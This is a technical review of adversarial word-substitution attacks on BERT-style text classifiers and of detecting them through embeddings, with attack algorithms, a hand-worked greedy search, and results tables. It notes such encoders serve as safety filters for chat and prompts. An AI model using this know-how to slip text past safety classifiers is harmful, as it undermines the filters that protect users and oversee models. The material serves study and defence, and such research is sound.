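# Adversarial Examples Against BERT-Style Text Classifiers and Their Detection in Embedding Space

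## BERT-style classifiers, their embeddings and the case for detection

A text classifier assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. An adversarial example is a text that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier's label changes from right to wrong, although a person would still read the text much as before. Early research on adversarial examples dealt mostly with images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. An attacker can't change a word that slightly, so attacks on text search through possible replacement words, typically near-synonyms.

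Many text classifiers are based on BERT, a neural network from Google that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018). BERT is an encoder, which processes a whole text at once and turns it into vectors (lists of numbers) rather than generating new text. To build a classifier, a developer takes an encoder already trained on a large body of general text, adds a small output layer with one output per label, and trains the whole network on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. The result is a BERT-style classifier, whether the encoder is BERT or a relative such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa.

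Encoders remain in use because they need little compute to process large volumes of text. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists document retrieval, the filtering of training data and reward modelling among their current uses. They are also used for safety filtering. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents an encoder that screens a request to a language model in 0.019 seconds, compared with 0.744 seconds for a generative moderator. The games platform Roblox (2025) runs an encoder over its chat to stop users from trading phone numbers and account names, with peaks above 200,000 queries a second. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a fine-tuned encoder to keep hazardous biology out of a language model's training data.

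### From a film review to a label

The tokenizer first splits a review such as "the cast is wonderful and the story never drags" into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in BERT has 30,000 entries. A common word is usually a single token, and the tokenizer breaks a word outside the vocabulary into smaller pieces. It also adds a classification token, [CLS], before the text and a separator at the end.

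For every token, the model then adds three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two input texts it belongs to (a review on its own counts as the first). In the base version of BERT, each sum is a list of 768 numbers, and these vectors pass through 12 layers. In each layer, self-attention updates every token's vector with information from all the other tokens, to the left and to the right, so "never" can change what "drags" contributes. Since [CLS] stands for no word, its vector after the last layer can serve as a summary of the whole text. In a BERT-style classifier, a text's embedding usually means this [CLS] vector.

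The output layer is linear. It holds one weight vector per class, w₊ for positive and w₋ for negative, and takes the dot product of each with the embedding h to get one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2.1 for positive and −1.3 for negative give probabilities of about 0.97 and 0.03.

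Because the output layer is linear, the decision boundary, where the two logits are equal, is a flat surface in the 768-dimensional space. Only the position of h along one direction, w₊ − w₋, affects which side it falls on. Two reviews can differ by any amount in the other 767 directions and still get identical probabilities. With four classes, at most three directions matter. Most directions in the embedding space therefore have no effect on the classifier's output, but a detector that takes the whole vector as input can use them.

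### Why fine-tuning groups the embeddings by class

BERT first learns to predict hidden tokens in books and Wikipedia articles, and whether one sentence followed another in the original text. Devlin and colleagues note that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation at this stage. Fine-tuning makes it meaningful by adjusting all the encoder's parameters along with the new output layer, typically in about three passes over the labelled data.

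The standard training loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For a positive review, this loss falls fastest when the embedding moves along (1 − p)(w₊ − w₋). Training adjusts the encoder so that the embedding moves roughly in that direction. This pushes all positive reviews in the same direction and all negative reviews in the opposite direction. The factor 1 − p makes the push strongest for reviews that the classifier still gets wrong, so their embeddings move closer to the rest of their class, and each class becomes more tightly grouped along w₊ − w₋. The loss has no comparable effect in directions that don't change the logits.

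Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, studied how fine-tuning groups embeddings by label. They divided embeddings into clusters so that each cluster contained a single label and no two clusters overlapped. On a set of questions with 50 labels, the smallest BERT model needed 399 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 after it. On tasks where the labels already formed separate clusters, fine-tuning moved those clusters further apart. It also made the layouts of the training and test embeddings less alike, with the correlation between them falling from 0.96 to 0.72 on one word-labelling task. A detector's description of normal text, if fitted to training embeddings, may therefore fit new, unaltered text less well.

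In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained image classifiers for 300 epochs or more, long after they had almost stopped making errors on the training data. Each embedding ended up nearly identical to the average for its class, an effect they named neural collapse. Training of BERT-style classifiers normally stops much earlier. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse in BERT-Base on two text datasets within a standard training run. Each class can therefore be pictured as a cloud of embeddings with its own width and shape, which a detector has to learn before it can identify a point as unusual.

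### What counts as an adversarial example

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, give a formal definition. Write F for the classifier, G for an ideal judge who always knows the right label, x for the original text and x′ for the altered one. Then x′ is a successful adversarial example if

G(x) = F(x) ≠ F(x′), and Cᵢ(x, x′) = 1 for every constraint i.

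The first part requires the classifier to classify the original text correctly and give the altered text a different label. Each constraint Cᵢ is a yes-or-no test of whether the two texts are close enough in some respect. A typical constraint runs both texts through a separate sentence encoder and requires the cosine similarity of the two vectors to exceed a threshold.

If an attacker changes "wonderful" to "marvellous" in the sample review and the label flips to negative, the result is an adversarial example. If the attacker writes "dreadful" instead, the label may also flip, but a reader would now consider the review negative too, so the constraints should reject the swap. Only the constraints can rule out such swaps, because the formula has no term for the correct label of x′. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) explains that the constraints are meant to ensure that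 people still assign the same label, the text keeps its meaning, and it reads as natural, grammatical language.

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the classifier. With black-box access, an attacker doesn't know the architecture, parameters or training data, and can only submit texts and read the predicted label and its confidence score. The attacker can still learn which words matter by deleting them one at a time and seeing how the confidence changes. With white-box access, the attacker has the model itself and can compute gradients, which show directly how the output responds to each part of the input. Attackers can get this kind of access to some real classifiers. Roblox has published a version of its chat filter, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a pair of BERT models that label prompts to a chatbot as benign or malicious, is free to download. An attacker with access to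 the classifier may still not have access to a detector placed beside it, or know that it exists.

### The recurring datasets

Most experiments in this field use the same four English text datasets. The lengths below come from Yoo and colleagues. The accuracies are for BERT-base on unaltered test data. Jin and colleagues measured them for IMDB, AG News and Yelp, and Devlin and colleagues for SST-2.

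| Dataset | Texts | Task | Classes | Median length (words) | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | film reviews | sentiment | 2 | 161 | 92.2% |
| AG News | news titles with short descriptions | topic | 4 | 44 | 94.6% |
| SST-2 | sentences from film reviews | sentiment | 2 | 16 | 93.5% |
| Yelp | restaurant reviews | sentiment | 2 | 152 | 96.1% |

The AG News topics are world, sports, business, and science and technology. In Yelp, one or two stars count as negative and four or five as positive. Text length makes a large difference to an attacker. Replacing a tenth of a median-length IMDB review means changing 16 words, which is the length of a median SST-2 text. Replacing two words in that SST-2 text changes an eighth of it.

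### Measuring a detector

A defender can try to make the classifier label altered texts correctly, or try to detect them and set them aside. Yoo and colleagues argue that detection is enough for many uses. For example, a company that classifies reviews to learn what its customers think gains nothing from an attacker's review, even if the classifier labels it correctly.

A detector gives each text a suspicion score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial texts that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean texts (unaltered texts from the dataset) that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

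Suppose a detector scores three adversarial texts 9, 7 and 4, and four clean texts 5, 3, 2 and 1. The adversarial text scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible adversarial-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 92%. A threshold of 6 catches two of the three attacks with no false alarms. Catching the third requires a threshold below 4, which also flags one of the four clean texts.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable if its false positive rate is too high at the chosen threshold. Yoo and colleagues fix that rate at 10% in their experiments. If one text in a thousand is an attack, a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 10% false positive rate will flag 900 attacks and 99,900 clean texts in every million. Deployed filters aim for a lower rate. Roblox reports that its chat filter catches 98% of target conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. The platform carries 6.1 billion messages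 a day, so if that rate held for all of them, the filter would wrongly flag roughly 60 million messages a day.

### The case for detection in four steps

The hope of finding adversarial examples through their embeddings starts from the manifold conjecture. As Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, state it, real data occupy a low-dimensional region, the data manifold, inside the much larger space of possible representations. Training teaches a network how to treat points in that region. Away from it the network's behaviour is undefined, and wrong answers are easy to find there. A full argument for detection needs four claims:

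1. Attacked texts have unusual embeddings. The word changes that flip the label also carry the [CLS] vector to places where the embeddings of clean texts are rare.

2. A score fitted on clean text can measure this. Modelling the probability of raw sentences is hard, but the defender owns the training data and can describe the cloud of embeddings that it produces, for instance with an average and a spread for each class. A new text then gets a score for how improbable its embedding is, and the defender needs no examples of attacks to compute it.

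3. The score separates attacks from harmless unusual texts. A film classifier will also meet reviews in dialect, reviews of concerts and complaints about parking, and these out-of-distribution texts may have rare embeddings with no attacker involved.

4. An attacker cannot cheaply remove the difference. Someone who knows about the detector can search for a text that flips the label and also gets an ordinary score, and the claim is that such texts are scarce, or that finding them costs many more queries or visibly damages the writing.

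## How word substitution attacks work

A word substitution attack searches through possible replacements for the words of a text and stops when the classifier's label changes. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, present a software library of 16 published attacks and break each one into four parts:

- The goal function tests whether an attempt has succeeded. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label. The goal function also scores failed attempts, usually by the probability that the classifier still gives to the correct label.
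- The transformation supplies candidate replacements, such as a word's synonyms in a thesaurus.
- The constraints, such as a minimum sentence similarity or a cap on the share of words changed, rule out some of the results.
- The search method sets the order in which the attack tries words and candidates.

An attacker can't try every combination of substitutions. If ten words of an SST-2 sentence have 50 candidate replacements each, and any word can also stay unchanged, there are 51¹⁰ possible versions, or about 10¹⁷. Most attacks therefore use a greedy search. They rank the words by importance to the classifier, replace the top word with the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most, and move to the next word without revisiting earlier choices. PWWS, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE work roughly like this. They differ mainly in where they get candidates and how strictly their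 constraints filter them.

### PWWS

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) describe probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. The attack takes its candidate replacements from WordNet, a large database of English words grouped by meaning. For a name, such as a person or a city, it also adds the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts with the correct label.

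Write P(y | x) for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y on text x. For each word wᵢ, PWWS tries every candidate and keeps the one that lowers this probability most. The drop is

ΔPᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ replaced by its best candidate).

PWWS also measures how much the classifier relies on the original word. This is the word's saliency, the drop in probability when a placeholder for an unknown word takes its place:

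Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ replaced by the placeholder).

The two quantities together give each word a score:

Hᵢ = [exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)] · ΔPᵢ.

PWWS then makes the swaps in descending order of H until the label changes. It computes the best candidates and their order from the original text and doesn't update them after a swap.

Saliency affects the order less than the formula might suggest. If two words have saliencies of 0.30 and 0.10, their weights differ only by a factor of exp(0.20), or about 1.22. The attack still replaces the less salient word first if its best candidate lowers the probability by more than 1.22 times as much as the other word's does.

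Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on older types of neural network, not on BERT. On IMDB, it cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5% while changing 3.8% of the words. When the attack chose synonyms by the same rule but replaced words in reading order, it cut accuracy to 10.0% and changed 15.1% of the words. Replacing words in a better order therefore mostly reduced the number of changes needed. In one example, changing "funny" to "laughable" was enough to flip the prediction from positive with 97% confidence to negative with 75% confidence.

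### TextFooler

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, ranks words by deleting them. Write x∖wᵢ for the text without word wᵢ. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the word's importance is

Iᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x∖wᵢ).

If the deletion changes the label to some other label ȳ, the formula adds the gain in that label's probability:

Iᵢ = [P(y | x) − P(y | x∖wᵢ)] + [P(ȳ | x∖wᵢ) − P(ȳ | x)].

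With two classes, any drop in one label's probability raises the other's by the same amount, so the second formula gives exactly twice the first. Words whose deletion flips the label therefore move to the top of the ranking. The attack then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them would break the grammar.

For each remaining word, TextFooler finds up to 50 nearest neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Other researchers had adjusted these vectors to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms because words like "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and end up close together.

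The candidate must then pass two checks. It must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the text with the candidate in place must be similar enough to the text before the swap, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder. The attacker can run both checks without querying the classifier.

TextFooler then queries the classifier with each remaining candidate. If any candidates flip the label, the attack picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the correct label's probability and moves on to the next word.

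The attack depends on ranking words to choose which ones to replace. Jin and colleagues tested this by choosing words at random instead, while changing the same share of words. BERT's accuracy on MR, a set of single sentences from film reviews, was then 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. On AG News it was 80.8%, compared with 12.5%. Synonym swaps generally do limited harm to BERT's accuracy, and the attack succeeds by finding the unusual swaps that do much more.

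### A greedy search by hand

Take the ten-word review "the cast is wonderful and the quiet story never drags", and suppose that a classifier gives it a 0.97 probability of being positive. All the probabilities in this example are illustrative and don't come from a real model. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn:

| Deleted word | P(positive) after deletion | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.38 | 1.18 |
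| wonderful | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| drags | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| story | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| cast | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| quiet | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| the, and, the | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Deleting "never" flips the label, so its importance is 2 × (0.97 − 0.38) = 1.18. But "never" is on the stop-word list, along with "the", "is" and "and", so the attack can't replace it and starts with "wonderful" instead.

| Step | Word | Candidates that pass the checks, with P(positive) | Choice |
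|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wonderful | fabulous 0.95, marvellous 0.94, tremendous 0.86, wondrous 0.78 | wondrous |
| 2 | drags | pulls 0.66, lags 0.58 | lags |
| 3 | story | narrative 0.52, storyline 0.47, tale 0.44 | storyline |

In the first two steps no candidate flips the label, so the attack keeps the one that gives the lowest positive probability. In the third, both "storyline" and "tale" bring that probability below one half. "Tale" lowers it further, but TextFooler picks "storyline" because the sentence encoder scores it as closer to the original text. The result is "the cast is wondrous and the quiet storyline never lags", which the classifier labels negative with a probability of 0.53. The attack changed three of the ten words and used 20 queries: one for the original, ten for the deletions and nine for the candidates.

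Each swap in the same search moves the text's embedding towards the decision boundary, and the last one takes it just across. The difference between the positive and negative logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, starts at about 3.5 and falls to 1.3, 0.3 and finally −0.1.

*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) tracks how synonym substitutions move a text's vector toward the decision boundary in real networks. The attack has white-box access and targets older types of network than BERT. At each step, it finds the nearest point on the boundary and picks the synonym that moves the vector furthest in that direction. In one positive review, changing "great" to "smashing" cut the distance to the boundary from 1.56 to 0.01 and the probability of the correct label from 96.4% to 50.1%. Changing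 "definitely" to "unquestionably" then moved the vector 0.79 past the boundary.

In a BERT-style classifier with two labels, the shortest path across the flat decision boundary is along w₋ − w₊. When no candidate word flips a positive label, TextFooler picks the one that lowers the positive probability most. This is also the word that moves the embedding furthest along w₋ − w₊, so TextFooler can find it without access to the embedding. The attack does not control movement in the other 767 directions.

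### BERT-Attack and BAE

A fixed list of neighbours doesn't account for the sentence around a word. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym list might replace "poor" with "broke". *BAE* and *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead get their candidates from BERT itself. Before fine-tuning, BERT is a masked language model (a predictor of hidden words), so its suggestions tend to fit the sentence.

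BERT-Attack ranks words by masking them. With o_y for the logit of the correct label, a word's importance is

Iᵢ = o_y(x) − o_y(x with wᵢ replaced by the mask token).

BERT-Attack leaves the text unmasked when it generates candidate replacements. Li and colleagues explain this with the sentence "I like the cat". If the attack masked "cat", the language model would find "dog" just as plausible. With "cat" visible, the predictions at that position stay closer to its meaning. Leaving the text unmasked also saves time, because one pass through the model gives the top K predictions for every position.

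BERT-Attack needs an extra step for rare words because the tokenizer splits them into pieces. For a word of t pieces, it takes K predictions for each piece, forms all Kᵗ combinations, and uses the language model to rank them by plausibility. On Yelp, adding this step lowered the classifier's accuracy under attack from 7.1% to 5.1%.

The language model doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so on sentiment tasks BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some antonyms and irrelevant words still get through. In one of their successful attacks, "I highly recommend it" became "I inordinately recommend it".

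BAE masks the word before the model predicts candidates. In "the food was good", the model may then predict "bad" for "good", which fits the grammar but reverses the review. To exclude such candidates, BAE relies on filters that it applies to the top 50 predictions. The sentence similarity must be at least 0.8, and a replacement must also have the same part of speech as the original word.

BAE can also insert words, by placing a mask to the left or right of an important word and filling it in. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four versions: replacement only, insertion only, either replacement or insertion at each position, and replacement followed by insertion. The insertion-only version turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". BERT labelled the new sentence negative, although two of the three inserted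 words are positive.

On MR, BAE's replacements alone cut BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1%. Its insertions alone cut it to 32.1%, and the two together cut it to 19.2%. TextFooler cut it to 30.7% in the same experiment. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BAE's replacements were less effective than TextFooler because the classifier and the candidate generator started out as the same network. A word that the language model rates as probable in a sentence may not change the classifier's internal representation much.

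TextAttack includes all four attacks, and many later experiments use its versions. Their default checks differ widely:

| Attack in TextAttack | Source of candidates | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet | no similarity check |
| TextFooler | counter-fitted word vectors, up to 50 | word similarity of at least 0.5, part of speech, sentence similarity |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model, up to 48 | at most 40% of words changed, sentence similarity of at least 0.2 |
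| BAE, replacement only | masked language model, up to 50 | part of speech, sentence similarity of at least 0.936 |

All four also skip stop words and never change the same word twice. The library's TextFooler accepts looser synonyms than the original, with a word similarity threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.7. Its sentence check compares each new version with the previous one, so small losses of meaning can add up over many swaps. The check also covers only a 15-word window and skips any text shorter than that, so it would not run on the ten-word review above.

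### Success rates in the original papers

Attack papers usually report accuracy after attack, which is the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack has tried every available option. They also report the share of words changed and the number of queries per text. The figures below are historical results against BERT-base, measured on 1,000 test texts per dataset. The TextFooler figures come from Jin and colleagues, and the BERT-Attack figures come from Li and colleagues.

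| Dataset (average words) | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (20) | TextFooler | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News (43) | TextFooler | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| AG News (43) | BERT-Attack | 94.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| Yelp (about 155) | TextFooler | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Yelp (about 155) | BERT-Attack | 95.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
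| IMDB (215) | TextFooler | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB (215) | BERT-Attack | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

BERT-Attack reduced classifier accuracy slightly more than TextFooler did, while changing fewer words and making fewer queries. It was also faster, taking 16 seconds per IMDB review compared with 42 for TextFooler.

Li and colleagues also ran an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts, combines the most successful ones and alters them again. It needed 6,493 queries per IMDB review, about 14 times as many as BERT-Attack, and left accuracy at 45.7%. A search that takes more computation can still find changes that a greedy one misses. Morris and colleagues ran a particle swarm attack, which also evolves a group of candidate texts. It fooled BERT on all 100 IMDB reviews they tried while changing only 1.2% of the words, but it had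 no similarity check. They kept the sample small because some of the slower attacks would have taken over four days on 1,000 reviews.

Attackers generally need access to the classifier they want to fool. Jin and colleagues tested whether IMDB reviews that had fooled one model would also fool another. BERT correctly labelled 87.9% of the reviews made for a recurrent network, and the recurrent network correctly labelled 85.1% of those made for BERT.

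### The same attacks under equal limits

Results for the same attack vary widely between papers. TextFooler left BERT with 13.6% accuracy on IMDB in Jin and colleagues' experiment and 32% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's. In Morris and colleagues' reproduction, it made BERT misclassify every review it had originally classified correctly. The test samples, fine-tuned models and thresholds all differed. Comparing attacks is of little use unless they run under the same constraints.

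Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tested a defence against attacks that all had the same limits. Each attack could change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB and Yelp. It could consider at most 50 candidate replacements per word, had to keep a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, and could make only a limited number of queries. The accuracies below are for classifiers without a defence.

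| Dataset | Classifier | Clean | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT | 94.4% | 39.2% | 27.9% | 39.0% |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 95.0% | 44.1% | 34.5% | 44.5% |
| IMDB | BERT | 92.2% | 6.5% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 93.2% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Yelp | BERT | 95.3% | 13.7% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Yelp | RoBERTa | 96.6% | 37.0% | 20.1% | 9.0% |

TextFooler reduces accuracy the most on AG News, and BERT-Attack does so on the two sets of long reviews. RoBERTa is more robust than BERT on AG News and Yelp, but both have almost no accuracy left on IMDB. Accuracy under attack depends more on the dataset than on the attack or classifier. Under TextFooler, BERT keeps 27.9% accuracy on AG News and 2.3% on IMDB, even though the attack is allowed to change three times as large a share of the words on AG News.

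### Why long texts are easier to attack

The main reason is that limits on an attack usually apply to the share of words changed. A 10% limit would allow only one swap in the ten-word review above, and the attack would fail with the positive probability still at 0.78. The same limit allows 16 swaps in a median-length IMDB review. If the difference between the logits again starts at 3.5, each swap only has to lower it by about 0.22 on average. The attack also has far more words in which to look for swaps with an unusually large effect.

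Long texts also make similarity checks easier to pass, because each swap changes a smaller part of the text. In Jin and colleagues' classification experiments, the share of words changed explained 94% of the variation in sentence similarity across datasets and models. A similarity check therefore works much like another limit on the share of words changed.

Another explanation, from Li and colleagues, is that classifiers base their decisions on a few words even when the text is long. Their results on a set of real and fake news articles support this. The articles averaged 885 words, and BERT-Attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 97.8% to 15.5% by changing 1.1% of the words, or about ten per article.

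Without a tight limit, text length matters much less. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on MR's 20-word sentences and 13.6% on IMDB's 215-word reviews. It changed 16.7% of the words in the MR sentences and 6.1% in the IMDB reviews, or about three words per sentence and 13 per review.

AG News is harder to attack than its length would suggest. Attacks had to change a larger share of its words than of MR's, although its texts are twice as long. One likely reason is that the task is topic classification. A sports report contains names, scores and team words that all indicate the same topic, and few of them have synonyms. Ren and colleagues also found PWWS less effective on tasks with many classes than on sentiment. Comparisons between IMDB and AG News therefore reflect differences in both text length and task.

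Longer texts take more queries to attack, though TextFooler used fewer per word on the longer datasets (about five) than on MR and AG News (about eight). Ranking the words alone takes one query per word before the first swap. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) describes a method that uses fewer queries. It removes whole sentences first, then ranks individual words only within the sentence that mattered most. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, this cut the average for a successful attack on IMDB from 425 queries to 362, while the success rate fell from 99% to 98%.

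### Gradient-based and character-level attacks

An attacker with white-box access can replace most of these queries with a gradient calculation. HotFlip, an early attack of this kind, estimates the effect of swapping word a for word b as

change in loss ≈ (v_b − v_a) · g,

where v_a and v_b are the two words' input vectors and g is the gradient of the loss at that position. One gradient calculation gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary. Gradients can also produce universal triggers, which *destroR* (2025) describes as fixed token sequences that cause errors on many different inputs.

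Other attacks use gradients only to rank the words. *Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) modified TextFooler to rank words this way and used it to attack a BERT classifier of tweets. *WADBERT* (2026) compared five attacks on a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests. The one that ranked words by gradient was the most effective, and TextFooler, one of the four black-box attacks, was the least effective.

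Greater access to a model doesn't always make an attack stronger, because the constraints on the attack matter too. Morris and colleagues tested HotFlip and TextFooler on a recurrent network with 77.3% accuracy on SST-2. HotFlip has access to the network's internals, but their library limits it to changing two words, and it reduced accuracy to 64.6%. TextFooler has no access to the internals but can change more words, and it reduced accuracy to 2.2%.

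Character-level attacks misspell words instead of replacing them. DeepWordBug, for example, turned "a special place in my heart" into "a special plcae in my herat". A misspelling can break a familiar word into pieces that the classifier doesn't associate with the word's meaning. Ren and colleagues left this attack out of their comparison because a spell checker can undo it. TextBugger combines misspellings with synonym swaps and can also replace a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet.

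### Newer classifiers and newer attacks

More recent encoders remain vulnerable. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) attacked three undefended classifiers on SST-2. TextFooler reduced accuracy from 91.5% to 6.6% for BERT, from 93.8% to 7.8% for RoBERTa and from 95.2% to 8.6% for DeBERTa-v3. DeBERTa-v3, the newest of the three, beat BERT by nearly four points on clean text and by two under this attack. TextBugger, in contrast, left BERT at 28.1% and DeBERTa-v3 at 39.7%.

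Belde and colleagues tried a greedy WordNet attack on both encoders and generative language models. On IMDB it flipped 99% of DistilBERT's correct predictions but only 70% of DeBERTa's. On Yelp the figures were 98% and 95%. Size alone evidently doesn't protect a classifier. The attack flipped 98% of the correct IMDB predictions from a classifier built on Llama 3, a much larger generative model, by changing 7% of the words.

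*Modeling the Attack* (2025) tests ModernBERT, an encoder with an updated design, on a different task: telling AI-written text from human writing. After training on altered examples, the classifier still had an AUROC of 96.2% under synonym replacement. When the test mixed several word-level alterations, the classifier detected only 53.3% of AI-written texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Because this training is a defence, these figures can't be compared with the undefended results above.

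Later attacks have mostly changed one part of the design at a time. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes CLARE, which uses RoBERTa to replace, insert or merge words, and A2T, which combines gradient ranking with counter-fitted vectors. The standard libraries have been slower to change. Wang and Lin note that TextAttack includes only methods developed before 2021 and OpenAttack stops at 2020. An attacker can now ask a large language model for substitutions that suit the whole text. The benchmark results for DeBERTa-v3 and Llama 3 don't cover this kind of attack, because the benchmark draws its candidates from word vectors, WordNet and simple misspellings.

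## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

Word substitution attacks rely on automatic constraints to reject swaps that change a text's correct label. When such a swap passes the constraints, the attack software records a success even though the classifier's new label is correct.

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as avoiding this problem, but early claims of this kind relied on the judgments of only a few people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports that two people judged the altered texts in the original paper for TextFooler, three each in those for BERT-Attack and BAE, and six in the one for PWWS.

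### Three example substitutions

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examines the quality of attacked texts and includes many sentences that fooled a BERT classifier of film reviews. Several of the researchers also developed the TextAttack library.

One review credits a film with "some clever bits" but finds it "only partly satisfying". Changing "bits" to "traits" flips BERT's label from negative to positive. The new phrase is slightly odd, but the criticism is intact, so this is a real adversarial example. BERT gave the original label a probability of only 60.8%, so the text was already close to the decision boundary.

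Another review calls a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and the classifier's prediction went from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive. The sentence still opens by calling the film "ho-hum", so readers could disagree about the right label. But the swap removed a complaint, so a more positive prediction seems reasonable.

TextFooler also turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical and would leave a reader struggling to say what the reviewer thought of the film. Grammatical errors are common in altered texts. Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, on 3,115 texts from TextFooler and a genetic attack. It found "a" or "an" before a plural word 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions.

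### Whether each change keeps the meaning

Morris and colleagues showed crowdworkers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers sampled 100 successful attacks per combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings for each. They required an average of 4 ("agree") to count the meaning as preserved. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

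The wording of the question put to raters matters because, as Morris and colleagues warn, people tend to call two passages "similar" if most of the words are the same, even when the meanings differ. This tendency may explain why earlier evaluations were more favourable.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) took 100 word swaps from each of four attacks on AG News and Yelp and showed each swap separately, in an 11-word window, to five crowdworkers. The workers rated how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that the swap preserved the meaning. The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for only 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 3% of BAE's.

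Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how many whole texts contain only acceptable swaps:

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of single swaps that people accept. With q = 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps has 5.8%, and one with three has 1.4%. Averaged over the attacks' actual numbers of swaps, the estimate is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. This is the source of the often repeated figure that 96% to 99% of these attacks don't preserve meaning.

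The formula treats swaps in the same text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, because people are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. The estimate may also be too low, because some texts probably contain many words with close synonyms and others few, so good swaps would cluster in the same texts. But even if all the swaps in a text were good or bad together, only roughly 24% of TextFooler's texts could be valid.

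### Whether the label survives

A text's meaning can change without changing its label. "The soup was cold" and "the soup was salty" say different things, but both are complaints. To test whether people would still give altered texts the same label, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers, using texts of up to 50 words, and asked 378 adults to judge the results. Each participant first saw ten unrelated texts, five altered and five original, one at a time. They marked each as positive or negative, rated how clear it was, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they compared four more altered texts with their originals.

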